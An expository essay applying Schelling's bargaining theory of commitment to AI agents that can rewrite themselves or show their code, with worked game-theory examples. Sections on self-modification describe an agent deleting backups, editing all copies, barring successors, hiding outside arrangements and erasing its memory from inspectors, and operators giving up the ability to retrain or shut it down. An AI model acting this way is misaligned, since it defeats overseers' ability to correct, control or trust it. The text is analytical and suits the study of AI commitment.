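# Schelling's commitment tactics and AI agents that can rewrite themselves or show their code

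## Why giving up options can strengthen a bargainer

Bargaining theory studies situations in which two parties would both prefer some agreement to none, but disagree about which agreement it should be. Examples include a seller and the one interested buyer, or a union and an employer. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that keeping as many options open as possible is often a mistake in such disputes, because a party that can still back down gives its rival a reason to wait until it does. In this literature, a *commitment* is a step that a party takes now to remove or penalise some of its own later choices. Schelling claimed that a bargainer who visibly makes a commitment can gain an advantage.

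Giving up options can strengthen a bargainer. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, where he kept seeing the idea at work. After moving to Yale, he set it out in full in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which describes a class of tactics that all rest on a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. Binding oneself is usually awkward and hard to prove for the people, firms and governments he wrote about, but it may be neither for a computer program, which is why his theory bears on AI agents.

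### The credibility problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gives the example of someone who threatens to blow up a room, with himself and one other person in it, unless the other person closes the window. The other person can leave the window open, because the threatener will still have a choice when the moment comes, and he will choose to live. A *threat* in the full sense is a commitment to do something that harms both sides if the other side does not comply, and so far the man has only made an announcement. His *execution cost*, what he would lose by carrying out the threat instead of dropping it, is his life, and both of them know it. A commitment is *credible* when the other side believes it because carrying it out would be the agent's best or only choice at the time.

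Two ideas from game theory make this precise. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player gains by changing only his own. *Backward induction* means starting at the last decision in a game, working out what the player there would choose, and taking that choice as given when analyzing the decision before it.

Schelling used a small game in which a Nash equilibrium depends on a threat that one player wouldn't carry out. Column moves first and picks I or II. If Column picks I, Row chooses between an outcome that gives Row 1 and Column 2 and an outcome that gives both of them nothing. If Column picks II, Column gets 1 and Row gets an outcome that Row likes better. Row would therefore like to threaten to leave both with nothing if Column picks I. If Column believes the threat, Column picks II, since 1 is better than 0, and Row never has to carry it out.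 That pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But once Column has picked I, Row will choose 1 over 0. Column can work this out, so Column picks I and gets 2. Row's threat works only if something has changed what Row would do after Column picks I.

Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt Row more than Column, although some game theorists of the time held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more. Column's decision depends on Column's own payoffs and on whether Column believes Row will carry out the threat, so Row's losses matter only if they affect that belief. For example, a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat works if the other driver believes it.

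Nuclear deterrence made all this urgent. After 1945 the United States wanted to protect distant allies by threatening a war that would also destroy the United States. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation". Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts that Schelling and others thought this policy would leave America to choose between suicide, if it carried out the threat, and surrender, if it abandoned the ally. An enemy who expected surrender had little reason to hold back.

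Schelling's way of making someone believe a claim was to make the claim true. In the 1956 essay, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He can say that $16,000 is his limit, but any buyer would say that. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. This tactic fails if the seller never learns of the bet or if the buyer can get out of it, for instance because the seller pays the third party a modest sum to release him.

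### A worked example: Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which each driver has a definite plan. In one, A goes straight and B swerves, and in the other they switch roles. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one will occur. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If B goes straight with probability p, A's expected payoff is −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, from going straight. These payoffs are equal when p is one in ten. If both drivers go straight with that probability, they crash in one of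 every hundred meetings on average, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

Suppose A now pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. B can either go straight and crash, for −10, or swerve, for −1, so B swerves and A gets 1. A gains because B can see that A can no longer swerve.

Slantchev's (2014) university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, present the same game as a crisis between two states, with a crash payoff of −5 instead of −10. In the equilibrium where both states gamble, each escalates one time in five and has an expected payoff of −0.2. A state that first burns its bridge, so that it cannot back down, gets 1. Slantchev says this works only if the other state can observe the step and nobody can reverse it.

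The first condition carries a lot of weight. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither sees the other do it in time, and each loses 10. Suppose A has to decide without knowing whether B has already committed, and puts the chance of that at q. Suppose also that an uncommitted driver notices a committed one in time to swerve, and that two uncommitted drivers both swerve. Then:

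- if A commits, A expects (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q
- if A holds back, A expects (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q

Committing is better only when 1 − 11q is greater than −q, that is, when q, the chance that the rival has already committed, is below one in ten. If two uncommitted drivers would gamble as in the third equilibrium, the threshold rises only slightly, to just under 11 per cent. A worse crash lowers the threshold, so the bargainer has to be surer that the rival has not already committed. With the other payoffs unchanged, a crash payoff of −C gives a threshold of one in C, which is one in five in Slantchev's version and one in a hundred when the crash payoff is −100.

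A could also commit without removing the option to swerve, by arranging to pay a fine for swerving. If B goes straight, A then gets −10 for going straight and −1 minus the fine for swerving, so A will go straight only if the fine is larger than 9. With a fine of 5, A still swerves and ends up with −6, and a well-informed B knows this. Schelling used different numbers to make the general point that a penalty too small to change a player's choice is just a self-inflicted loss.

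### Commitments, threats and promises

Throwing out the steering wheel is an *unconditional commitment*. It fixes what A will do whatever B does, which has the same effect as moving first. A threat instead commits A to a particular reaction to B's choice. Schelling describes it as a commitment to a strategy for the second move, useful where moving first would not be enough. He proposed the term *warning* for a statement of what someone would want to do anyway, such as a householder telling a trespasser that he will call the police. A warning may be hard to convey convincingly, but the speaker needs no commitment to make himself follow through.

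A *promise* is a commitment to another party, who can hold the promiser to it or release him from it. Schelling observed that corporations benefit from their legal right to be sued. Without it, a firm could hardly borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could make it keep its word. He also described a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both men want the prisoner to be able to promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding.

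Slantchev points out that a threat burdens the one who makes it if it fails, while a promise does so if it succeeds. A very firm threat can therefore be little burden to make, because if the other side is sure that punishment would follow, it complies and the punishment never happens. This works only if the other side understands the threat and is able to comply.

A threat often has to be paired with a promise. Schelling gives a game in which Column would get 5 if left alone. Row threatens an action that cuts this to 1 unless Column makes the choice Row wants. The threat alone fails because Row would be tempted to take the harsh action even after Column complied, leaving Column with 0. If Row also promises not to punish compliance, Column gets 4 for complying and 1 for defying, so it complies. An agent that could bind itself to punish defiance, but not to refrain from punishing compliance,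 could not get Column to comply.

### Three ways to bind oneself

Schelling's examples range from trade unions to traffic, and three ways of making a commitment recur in them. One is to cut off your own retreat. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966), describes an army whose enemy keeps advancing because it expects the army to retreat across a bridge. Once the army has burned the bridge, the enemy has to plan for an opponent who can only fight.

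A bargainer can also hand the decision to a *delegate*, a person or machine authorized to act under instructions that the principal has fixed. In the 1956 essay, the delegate is a purchasing agent who may pay at most $16,000 and whose directors cannot meet again for several months.

The remaining option is to become someone who does not weigh the consequences. Schelling argued in 1960 that it can be rational to wish for the power to suspend one's own rationality, since threats do not work on a person who cannot understand them, and a person who seems not to care about injury can threaten almost anything. He was less hopeful about this as a policy for governments, writing in 1966 that it is not easy to change one's character and that becoming fanatical would be a large sacrifice to make for convincing threats.

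Whichever route the bargainer takes, the aim is to leave the other side with what lawyers call the last clear chance. The doctrine comes from accident law, where the blame falls on whoever could still have prevented a collision after the other party no longer could. In bargaining, the party in that position has to give way.

Bargainers may seldom bind themselves in practice. Reiter argues that the standard picture of the Cold War, in which states tied their hands to make their threats believable, is false. On his account, leaders avoid binding themselves because a bound state can be dragged into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments that leave a way out. Schelling emphasized the lack of means instead, finding it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, only a collection of methods that are mostly ambiguous, unsure or seldom available.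 An easy and reliable new method should make binding much more common if bargainers have simply lacked the means, but many will ignore it if they prefer to stay flexible, at least when the stakes are comparable to those of nuclear war. Both explanations are probably partly true.

### When commitment costs nothing

Schelling asked what would happen if bargainers always had a way to commit themselves. He imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's true limit, the first to name a price and add those words ends the bargaining and takes nearly all the gain. If only some people belong to the culture, and everyone knows who they are, the members have the advantage over the rest. He then supposed that the two sides bargain by post. A letter binds its writer when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only on delivery.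 Both may therefore sign before either letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible positions and prevents a sale. He thought that awareness of this danger would make people slower to commit, but he did not say by how much.

Software agents come closer to that culture than any person or government, because they can modify themselves and show their code. *Self-modification* is an agent's change to its own code, goals, decision procedure or weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour). A driver who wants to be incapable of swerving has to alter the car, but a program could delete its own instruction to swerve, or rewrite the goal that made swerving attractive. The change of character that Schelling thought so difficult might take it a few seconds. Schelling also considered communicating one's intentions the hardest part of deterrence. A program with readable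 code can let a rival inspect the procedure that will make the decision, instead of having to persuade the rival that it means what it says. The code is evidence only if the rival can understand it, if it is the code that will run, and if the agent cannot quietly change itself back.

In the Chicken game, showing code and rewriting oneself have opposite effects on the risk of a crash. If B reads A's code in time and sees that A is committed, B will swerve and lose 1, whereas if B had to guess, it might crash and lose 10. But B can rewrite itself as easily as A can, which raises q, the chance that B has already committed by the time A decides. If q is above one in ten, A does better not to commit. If B expects A to hold back for that reason, B has a strong incentive to commit, and A can reason the same way about B. Whether easy commitment makes bargaining safer or makes ruinous clashes more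 likely depends a good deal on whether the agents read each other's code before they rewrite themselves.

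## Burning bridges by self-modification, and what makes it irreversible

An army that burns its bridge to deter an attack has to do so before the enemy commits to attacking. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, point out that an enemy that commits first gets an easy victory.

A program can burn a bridge by deleting part of its own decision procedure. Suppose that whenever a rival refuses an agent's terms, the agent runs a routine that estimates what it would lose by carrying out its threat and what it would lose by dropping it. The agent then picks the smaller loss. A rival that reads this code knows that the agent will drop its threat if carrying it out would be worse for the agent. So the agent deletes the comparison, and a refusal now leads straight to the threatened action. A trained neural network may have no such routine to delete, and would then have to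 make the same change through *fine-tuning*, which is further training that alters a model's weights.

An agent that can rewrite itself once can usually do so again. The army can't rebuild its bridge mid-battle, but the agent may still have the access it used to make the edit. If the rival refuses, the agent can restore the deleted lines and back down.

### When a threat survives the wish to undo it

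Once the rival has refused, the agent can either carry out the threat and lose e, the execution cost, or undo the edit that committed it and lose k, the *revocation cost*. The threat stands only if k is at least e (assuming the agent follows through when the two are equal).

Suppose an agent would lose e = 5 by carrying out its threat. If backing out would lose it only k = 3, it will back out. A rival that knows both numbers therefore refuses to comply, and the agent ends up 3 worse off than if it had never made the threat. A small fine for swerving failed in the Chicken game for the same reason. If k = 8, the agent will carry out the threat rather than back out. A rival that would lose more from the threat than from complying gives in, and the agent avoids both losses.

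Partial commitment supports small threats but not large ones. An agent with k = 3, for example, can still make threats that would lower its payoff by 3 or less if carried out.

The condition matters as long as someone who can undo the edit still compares e and k. An agent that no longer cares about the comparison won't undo the edit, however easy that would be. But its operator might, and then the relevant e and k are the operator's.

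### How revocation costs divide the gains

Economists have modelled bargainers who can back down at a cost, and found that this cost affects who gets what even when nobody backs down. In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two players each announce the share of a cake they want, and either can later retreat at a cost. Under certain assumptions about these costs, the game has a single equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with her marginal cost of revoking, the added cost of conceding each further bit of cake.

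*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) gives a version that is easy to solve by hand. Two players demand shares z₁ and z₂ of a pie of size 1. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other has left her. If player i accepts, she also loses kᵢ times the excess, z₁ + z₂ − 1. If both stick, both get nothing.

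Suppose k₁ = k₂ = 1, and player 1 demands 0.9, leaving 0.1. Player 2 could accept that, but she could also demand 0.25, which creates an excess of 0.15. If she then gave in, she would get 0.1 and lose 0.15, so she prefers to stick and get nothing. Player 1 would get 0.75 and lose 0.15 by giving in, so he gives in. In the terms used above, player 2's commitment stands because her execution cost of 0.1 is below her revocation cost of 0.15, while player 1's fails because his execution cost of 0.75 is above his revocation cost, also 0.15. Player 2's execution cost is low because player 1 demanded so much.

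Ruling out every split that a player could upset in this way leaves a range. Dutta shows that the ratio z₂/z₁ must lie between k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁. For particular costs this gives:

| k₁ | k₂ | Player 2's share of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% to 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 67% to 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 48% to 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 78% to 80% |

Player 2 gains when her cost of conceding rises. When both players' costs rise in proportion, the range of possible divisions narrows, and in the limit the players divide the pie in the ratio of their costs. So two agents that can both make their edits harder to undo may gain no advantage over each other.

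A later model, in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2023), lets the players make new demands after each failed round. Patience now matters too. If the two costs are equal and very high, and player 1 values a payoff one round later at 90 per cent of its present worth while player 2 values it at 95 per cent, player 2 gets twice as much as player 1. This holds if the players would always renegotiate a wasteful plan, in which case they agree at once. In other equilibria, the players make incompatible demands for several rounds before reaching a deal.

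Caruana and Einav model which side commits first. Players announce what they will do on a fixed date and can change their plans until then, but the cost of changing rises as the date approaches. In one example, an incumbent firm may fight a possible entrant, and a change of plan at time t costs t. If the entrant plans to enter and the incumbent plans to fight, the incumbent would gain 3 by giving up the fight, and the entrant would gain 10 by staying out. The incumbent is therefore committed once t passes 3, while the entrant can still profitably change its plan until t reaches 10. The entrant foresees this and never enters, so the incumbent never has to fight. When both players face the same rising cost of changing plans, the one with less to gain from changing is committed first.

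A self-modified agent could be in a similar position if undoing its edit became harder as old versions disappeared. But in each of these models, both sides know how much they would lose by backing down. Dutta contrasts them with an earlier model by Vincent Crawford, from 1982, in which players learn this only after making their demands. Crawford used it to explain why bargaining sometimes fails.

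### The ways back

k is the smallest loss an agent can take to undo its self-modification. If retraining itself would mean a loss of 20 but loading an old file would mean a loss of 3, its k is 3.

Restoring a saved backup is probably the easiest way to undo the edit. Developers routinely keep earlier versions of code and weights, and loading one may take minutes. The agent could prevent this by deleting every backup, but it would struggle to prove that it had, since a copy could remain on an undisclosed disk. Complete records of the agent's storage and network traffic would be better evidence, if someone the rival trusts had kept them since before the edit.

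An unedited copy of the agent may be running, and it could take over the negotiation or order the edited copy to stop. To prevent this, the agent could edit all its copies at once, or give the edited copy sole control of whatever the threat depends on, such as a server or an account, so that the other copies can't decide whether the threat is carried out.

Even if every copy is edited, the agent could build a successor that lacks the commitment and transfer its assets to it. To prevent this, the edit would have to bar transfers to any system without the same commitment. Such a rule is hard to write without gaps, because an agent can also pass on influence by lending, hiring or giving advice. It may be easier to bind the assets than the program, for instance with a deposit that the agent forfeits if it backs down.

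The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, can retrain it or shut it down. If the operator bears the execution cost, it will most want to do this when the threat falls due, much as an employer might then give a human delegate new instructions. The operator could commit itself not to intervene by giving up its access to the weights, or by accepting a penalty of at least e for using that access. Without access, though, it could not correct an agent that made a mistake, and a penalty would make correction expensive. Operators of today's models keep extensive control over them.

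The hardest thing to rule out is probably an arrangement the agent made in its surroundings before the edit. Leskelä warns in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that someone could inspect the internal structure of an agent that had made itself readable and still miss something it had secretly changed outside itself beforehand. The agent might have set a timer on another machine to restore its old weights, or paid someone to disable the device it now threatens to use. The edited code would be exactly what the agent claimed, and the agent might even have erased its own memory of the arrangement. A trusted record of everything it did before the edit would help, as would moving it to new hardware it had never had access to. Leskelä expects such checks to be costly and thinks requiring an agent to hide no relevant context at all would be impossibly strict.

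Closing some of these routes may achieve nothing. Suppose restoring a backup would reduce the agent's payoff by 3, handing over to an unedited copy by 4, and retraining by 12. With e = 5, deleting the backup only raises k from 3 to 4, and the threat still fails. If the agent also rules out handing over to the copy, k rises to 12 and the threat works.

### Why the rival has to see the edit

An edit that nobody can undo is still useless if the rival doesn't know about it. The rival refuses as before, and the agent can no longer back down.

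The rival may see the edit, but not quite reliably. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in the observation of the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. A game from an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) shows why. The leader chooses S or C, and then the follower does the same. The table gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in Deutschmarks.

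| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who sees the leader's move does best to copy it, so the leader plays S and gets 4.80 rather than the 3.20 that C would bring. Now suppose the follower's report of that move is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that the leader plays S, she will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can secretly play C and get 6.40, so she has no grounds for her certainty. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where both play C. Similarly, a rival who was certain that an agent had edited itself would dismiss any evidence that it hadn't, so the agent could skip the edit.

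Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. When the noise is small, one of these equilibria always comes close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the game above, with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S after a report of S, and plays S slightly less than half the time after a report of C. This removes the leader's temptation to cheat, and the leader can expect about 4.78, almost the full 4.80.

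Huck and Müller had economics students play the game for money, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level and a new opponent every round. With 1 per cent noise, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in an extra session of ten rounds from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted the report, answering with C only 16 of the 212 times that a noisy report showed S. Bagwell's result described inexperienced players facing 10 per cent noise fairly well, but not once they had some practice.

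The follower might also be able to observe the leader more precisely. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the follower can spend resources to get a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. A rival that can spend more computing time reading an agent's code is in roughly this position.

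So accidental noise probably doesn't destroy the value of a visible edit. But the errors in the experiment were random, since they came from numbered chips that students drew from an urn, and an agent that wants to look more committed than it is would produce errors deliberately.

### When only the agent knows its revocation cost

A rival may see the edit but not know how hard it would be to undo. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a related problem in contracts. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court gives the investor her endowment. A borrower with a large endowment has little reason to default, but only she knows how large it is.

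If the investor could see the endowment, a borrower with a large one would earn more. By Li's formulas, a borrower with 0.75 or more would raise 0.5 and earn 0.25, while one with 0.24 would raise 0.2 and earn 0.16. When the endowment is hidden and might be as low as 0.24, every borrower earns 0.16, however unlikely the investor thinks that is.

The reason is that a weak borrower would copy any offer that brought a strong one a larger loan. Suppose both made the same offer and only the strong one meant to repay. The investor, fearing default, would lend less than if he were sure of repayment. The strong borrower could then offer a lower rate, at which an investor who was sure of repayment would lend only slightly less than before. She would save more in interest than she lost through the smaller loan. A borrower who planned to default would lose by making this offer, because she never pays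 the interest and only wants a big loan. The investor should therefore infer that whoever makes the offer will repay, so the strong borrower abandons the shared offer. This relies on the Intuitive Criterion, a standard assumption that people attribute an unexpected offer only to those who could gain by making it. Li notes that earlier work on repeated relationships selected equilibria differently and reached the opposite conclusion.

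By analogy, if an agent's k is 8 but the rival can't rule out that it is 3, the agent would have to bargain as if it were 3, and its threat with e = 5 would be worthless. The analogy is imperfect because a weak borrower is exposed when the loan falls due, while a bluffer whose threat works never has to carry it out and so may go undetected. Suppose the rival loses 2 if it complies and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should comply whenever it thinks the chance that k is at least e is above one in five. Both bluffers and agents with a high k could then do better than Li's result suggests.

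Li concludes that disclosure before a deal helps only if it rules out the worst case. Something similar should hold for a rival that suspects a bluff. Proof that k is at least 5 for every way of undoing the commitment would be enough to convince it, even if it didn't know k exactly.

### Inspecting a complex agent

Could one AI system obtain such proof about another? Leskelä sorts the possible sources of credibility into six groups:

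- agents whose internal workings are readable to each other
- a much more capable arbitrator, which the agents build together to verify what each intends
- networks of partial trust, in which A trusts B because they share components, B trusts C because they share a history, and B can therefore vouch for each to the other
- simple automatic devices
- delegates with different incentives from their principals
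- repeated dealings, in which an agent has a reputation to lose or others can punish it

Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in all of them. An arbitrator might cost more to run than the agents would gain from their deals. A good reputation earned when stakes were low is weak evidence of what an agent will do when they are much higher, because even a dishonest agent would behave well at low stakes.

Commitment by self-modification relies mainly on others being able to read the agent's internals, and Leskelä doubts that they can. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, and more varied, unlike the agents with compact, elegant code that early writers on AI safety often imagined. An inspector who can interpret some of an agent's decisions may still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular dispute, especially if the agent is more capable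 than the inspector and is trying to hide something. Leskelä gives the example of the nematode *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers still mostly don't understand after years of work.

One reply is that the rival can run the network without understanding it. A rival with a copy of the agent's weights has everything it needs to do this, unlike biologists, who have the worm's wiring diagram but lack most of the connection strengths they would need to simulate it. The rival can place the copy in an imagined negotiation, refuse its demand and see what it does. If the copy carried out the threat in all of 20 independent trials, a standard 95 per cent bound would put the chance that it does so at 86 per cent or more, far above the one in five at which the rival in the earlier example should comply.

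The reply is good as far as the network's behaviour goes, but the 86 per cent figure holds only if the trials resemble the real dispute, since a network that could tell them apart might behave differently in each. The rival also needs to know that this network will make the decision, and it cannot learn about backups, successors or a timer on another machine by running the network. Behavioural tests could therefore replace much of the inspection that Leskelä considers difficult, provided that something else fixes which network is in charge.

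Any such check needs the rival's cooperation, and Leskelä argues that this makes threats harder to verify than offers to cooperate. A trading partner will gladly help confirm a promise it expects to gain from, but the target of a threat may prefer not to look, and an agent that expects this would be unwise to bind itself. Simple destructive devices are an exception, since a target can easily understand them. Refusing to look protects the target only if the agent learns of the refusal before it makes the edit. If the agent has already bound itself, the target still faces the threat, just as a driver in a game of chicken still faces a collision if he shuts his eyes while the other throws out the steering wheel.

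## Delegating the decision to an agent with fixed instructions

A bargainer who would give in under pressure can send a delegate who won't. When the rival refuses, the bargainer may want to concede, but only the delegate can now make that decision.

Schelling thought a delegate could help in two ways. The delegate may carry instructions that are hard to change and known to the other side, like the purchasing agent who could pay at most $16,000. Schelling's political example is a government negotiating within limits set by law, when the legislature clearly will not meet in time to change them. A delegate may also have different interests from the principal's. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it will face many more claims and needs a reputation for following through. Schelling noted that extortionists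 employ thugs and sadists, whom victims expect to carry out a threat. The same reasoning has led governments to consider giving machines control of nuclear retaliation.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of an agent with irreversible instructions to play one strategy. But most principals want a delegate who can still respond to events, so they give him goals or incentives instead. The standard economic model of delegation shows what this can achieve and what happens when both sides do it.

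### Two firms and their managers

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied firms whose owners care only about profit but may pay their managers for something else. John Vickers had analysed a similar model in 1985. Suppose two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The highest price anyone will pay for a unit is 100, and each unit produced by either firm lowers the price by 1. A unit costs 40 to make, so the gap between the highest price and the unit cost, m, is 60.

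If firm B produces q units, firm A makes the most profit by producing (60 − q)/2, so A produces less when it expects B to produce more. When both firms maximise profit, each produces 20 units and earns 400, or m²/9.

Now A's owner pays her manager partly for profit and partly for sales revenue. Costs don't reduce revenue, so the manager behaves as if a unit cost less than 40. With the mix that is best for the owner, he behaves as if it cost 25. B's manager knows about this contract and still maximises profit, so he produces less because he expects A to produce more. A produces 30 and earns 450 (m²/8), while B produces 15 and earns 225 (m²/16). A could not earn more by announcing its output first and binding itself to it.

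B's owner can use the same tactic. If both owners choose contracts at the same time, each manager behaves as if a unit cost 28, and each owner earns 288, or 2m²/25.

| Who pays for sales | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A's owner | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both owners | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

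Both owners would prefer to return to profits of 400 each, but neither can do so alone. If B's owner went back to paying only for profit while A's manager still behaved as if a unit cost 28, B's profit would fall from 288 to 256. Although the tactic raises a firm's profit when only that firm uses it, its use by both has cut each firm's profit by 28 per cent. This outcome is much milder than a crash in Chicken because the managers keep adjusting to each other. Buyers also gain from the lower price.

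The result depends on how rivals react to aggression. Fershtman and Judd also consider firms that sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. If one firm credibly raises its price, the other wants to raise its own. Each owner therefore pays her manager to hold back on sales, and both firms earn more than they would without the contracts. In the first market, toughness makes the rival retreat, so each side wants to be tougher, and delegation hurts both. Bargaining over threats usually resembles the first market more than the second.

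A rigid delegate would also avoid the loss. If B's manager has orders to produce exactly 20 whatever A does, A gains nothing by making its own manager aggressive, and A's best output is also 20. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners would find such orders unattractive when demand is uncertain, since they want a manager who can respond to it. But a manager who responds to demand will normally respond to the rival's contract as well, which gives the rival a reason to manipulate him.

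### Instructions the rival cannot see

A's owner gains from an aggressive manager only because B's manager knows about the contract. If B's manager couldn't see it and expected A to produce 20, B would produce 20 too. If A's owner then told her manager to behave as if a unit cost 25, he would produce 27.5, the price would fall to 52.5, and A would earn about 344 instead of 400. She would earn more by paying him for profit alone. B's manager can work this out, so both firms produce 20 and earn 400 each.

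Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether hidden contracts can work as commitments. He argued that they cannot change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems between them, such as getting the agent to work hard.

Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a contract that a principal writes for ordinary reasons may also commit the agent. For example, if everyone knows that firms in an industry have to pay commission to get their sales staff to work, rivals can expect hard selling without reading their contracts.

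Hidden instructions can also support a threat that the other side already believes. In Schelling's small game from the first section, Row wants to threaten to leave both players with nothing if Column picks I. Suppose Column believes that Row has secretly hired a delegate who would carry out the threat. Column then picks II and the delegate never has to act, so Row loses nothing by having hired him, and Column's belief is consistent with what Row does. This fits Katz's result, since the outcome was already a Nash equilibrium and the delegate only makes the threat credible. Later theorists extended the idea to games in which both players can sign hidden contracts.

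Row can't rely on this, though. If Column believes that there is no such delegate, Column picks I, and Row would only lose by having hired one. The outcome depends on what Column believes, and a contract that Column can't see doesn't change that belief. In the two-firm example even this possibility disappears, because the game without delegates has only one Nash equilibrium.

### Instructions the principal can rewrite

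Showing the rival a contract does not create a commitment if the principal can replace it afterwards. Suppose B's manager reads the aggressive contract and fixes his output at 15. A's owner then secretly offers her manager a new contract that pays only for profit. Under it, A's manager produces 22.5 instead of 30, and A earns about 506 instead of 450. The owner can share the extra 56 with her manager, so he has no reason to refuse. If B expects this, it will ignore the contract it was shown.

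Economists call such a change *renegotiation*. In the terms of the previous section, sticking to the old contract has an execution cost of 56, so the contract binds A's owner only if her revocation cost is at least 56. The temptation to renegotiate can be far greater with a threat, because a principal whose delegate is about to start a ruinous strike or lawsuit may offer him a great deal to stop.

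Schelling's purchasing agent, who merely follows orders, will usually accept new ones, so his firmness lasts only as long as his directors can't meet. The insurance company has its own reason to go to court, and to stop it the driver would have to compensate it for the damage to its reputation. A delegate who cares about the outcome is harder to call off, but also harder to correct if the principal has misjudged the situation.

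### Delegates in the laboratory

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested delegates in an ultimatum game. A proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Delegation raised the proposer's share both when proposers had to use a delegate and when they could choose whether to use one.

Commitment can't explain the proposers' gain, because a proposer's offer is final whether or not a delegate makes it. Responders may instead have been reluctant to punish a greedy proposer when a rejection would also hurt the delegate. So the gain is poor evidence for Schelling's theory, even though it shows that delegation can help proposers.

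The responder's side provides a better test, since a responder would like to commit to rejecting low offers. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), responders did benefit from a delegate when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. Fershtman and Gneezy found that delegation reduced the responder's share when proposers could not see whether the responder had delegated, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer. A rival may therefore assume that a secretly hired delegate will accept a low offer, even if that delegate would reject it.

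Experiments have had more trouble reproducing the damaging contest between two owners. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners in a two-firm market chose between paying their managers for profit and adding a sales bonus. Theory predicts that they will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. An aggressive delegate is useful only if the other side's delegate gives way. Managers with unequal contracts did not behave as the theory predicts, so the bonus was not worth choosing.

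People may also demand less than a commitment would let them. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, the responder could first bind herself to reject any offer below a chosen amount, much as if she had sent a delegate with that minimum. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get without an agreement. Responders instead committed to only a little over half of the 12 euros.

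When both players could commit at the same time, they also settled near an even split. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions with commitments lost almost no money, whereas pairs playing the ordinary ultimatum game kept losing money through rejections. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. The result is encouraging for cheap commitment among people who share a standard of fairness. Two programs built to maximise their owners' income might have no such standard, and even people may disagree about what is fair when there is no obvious even split.

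How a human delegate will use his instructions is also somewhat uncertain. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), proposers set binding limits on what an intermediary could offer, and intermediaries treated these limits much like optional suggestions. A rival who knows only the limit may therefore predict the offer badly.

### Handing over to a successor

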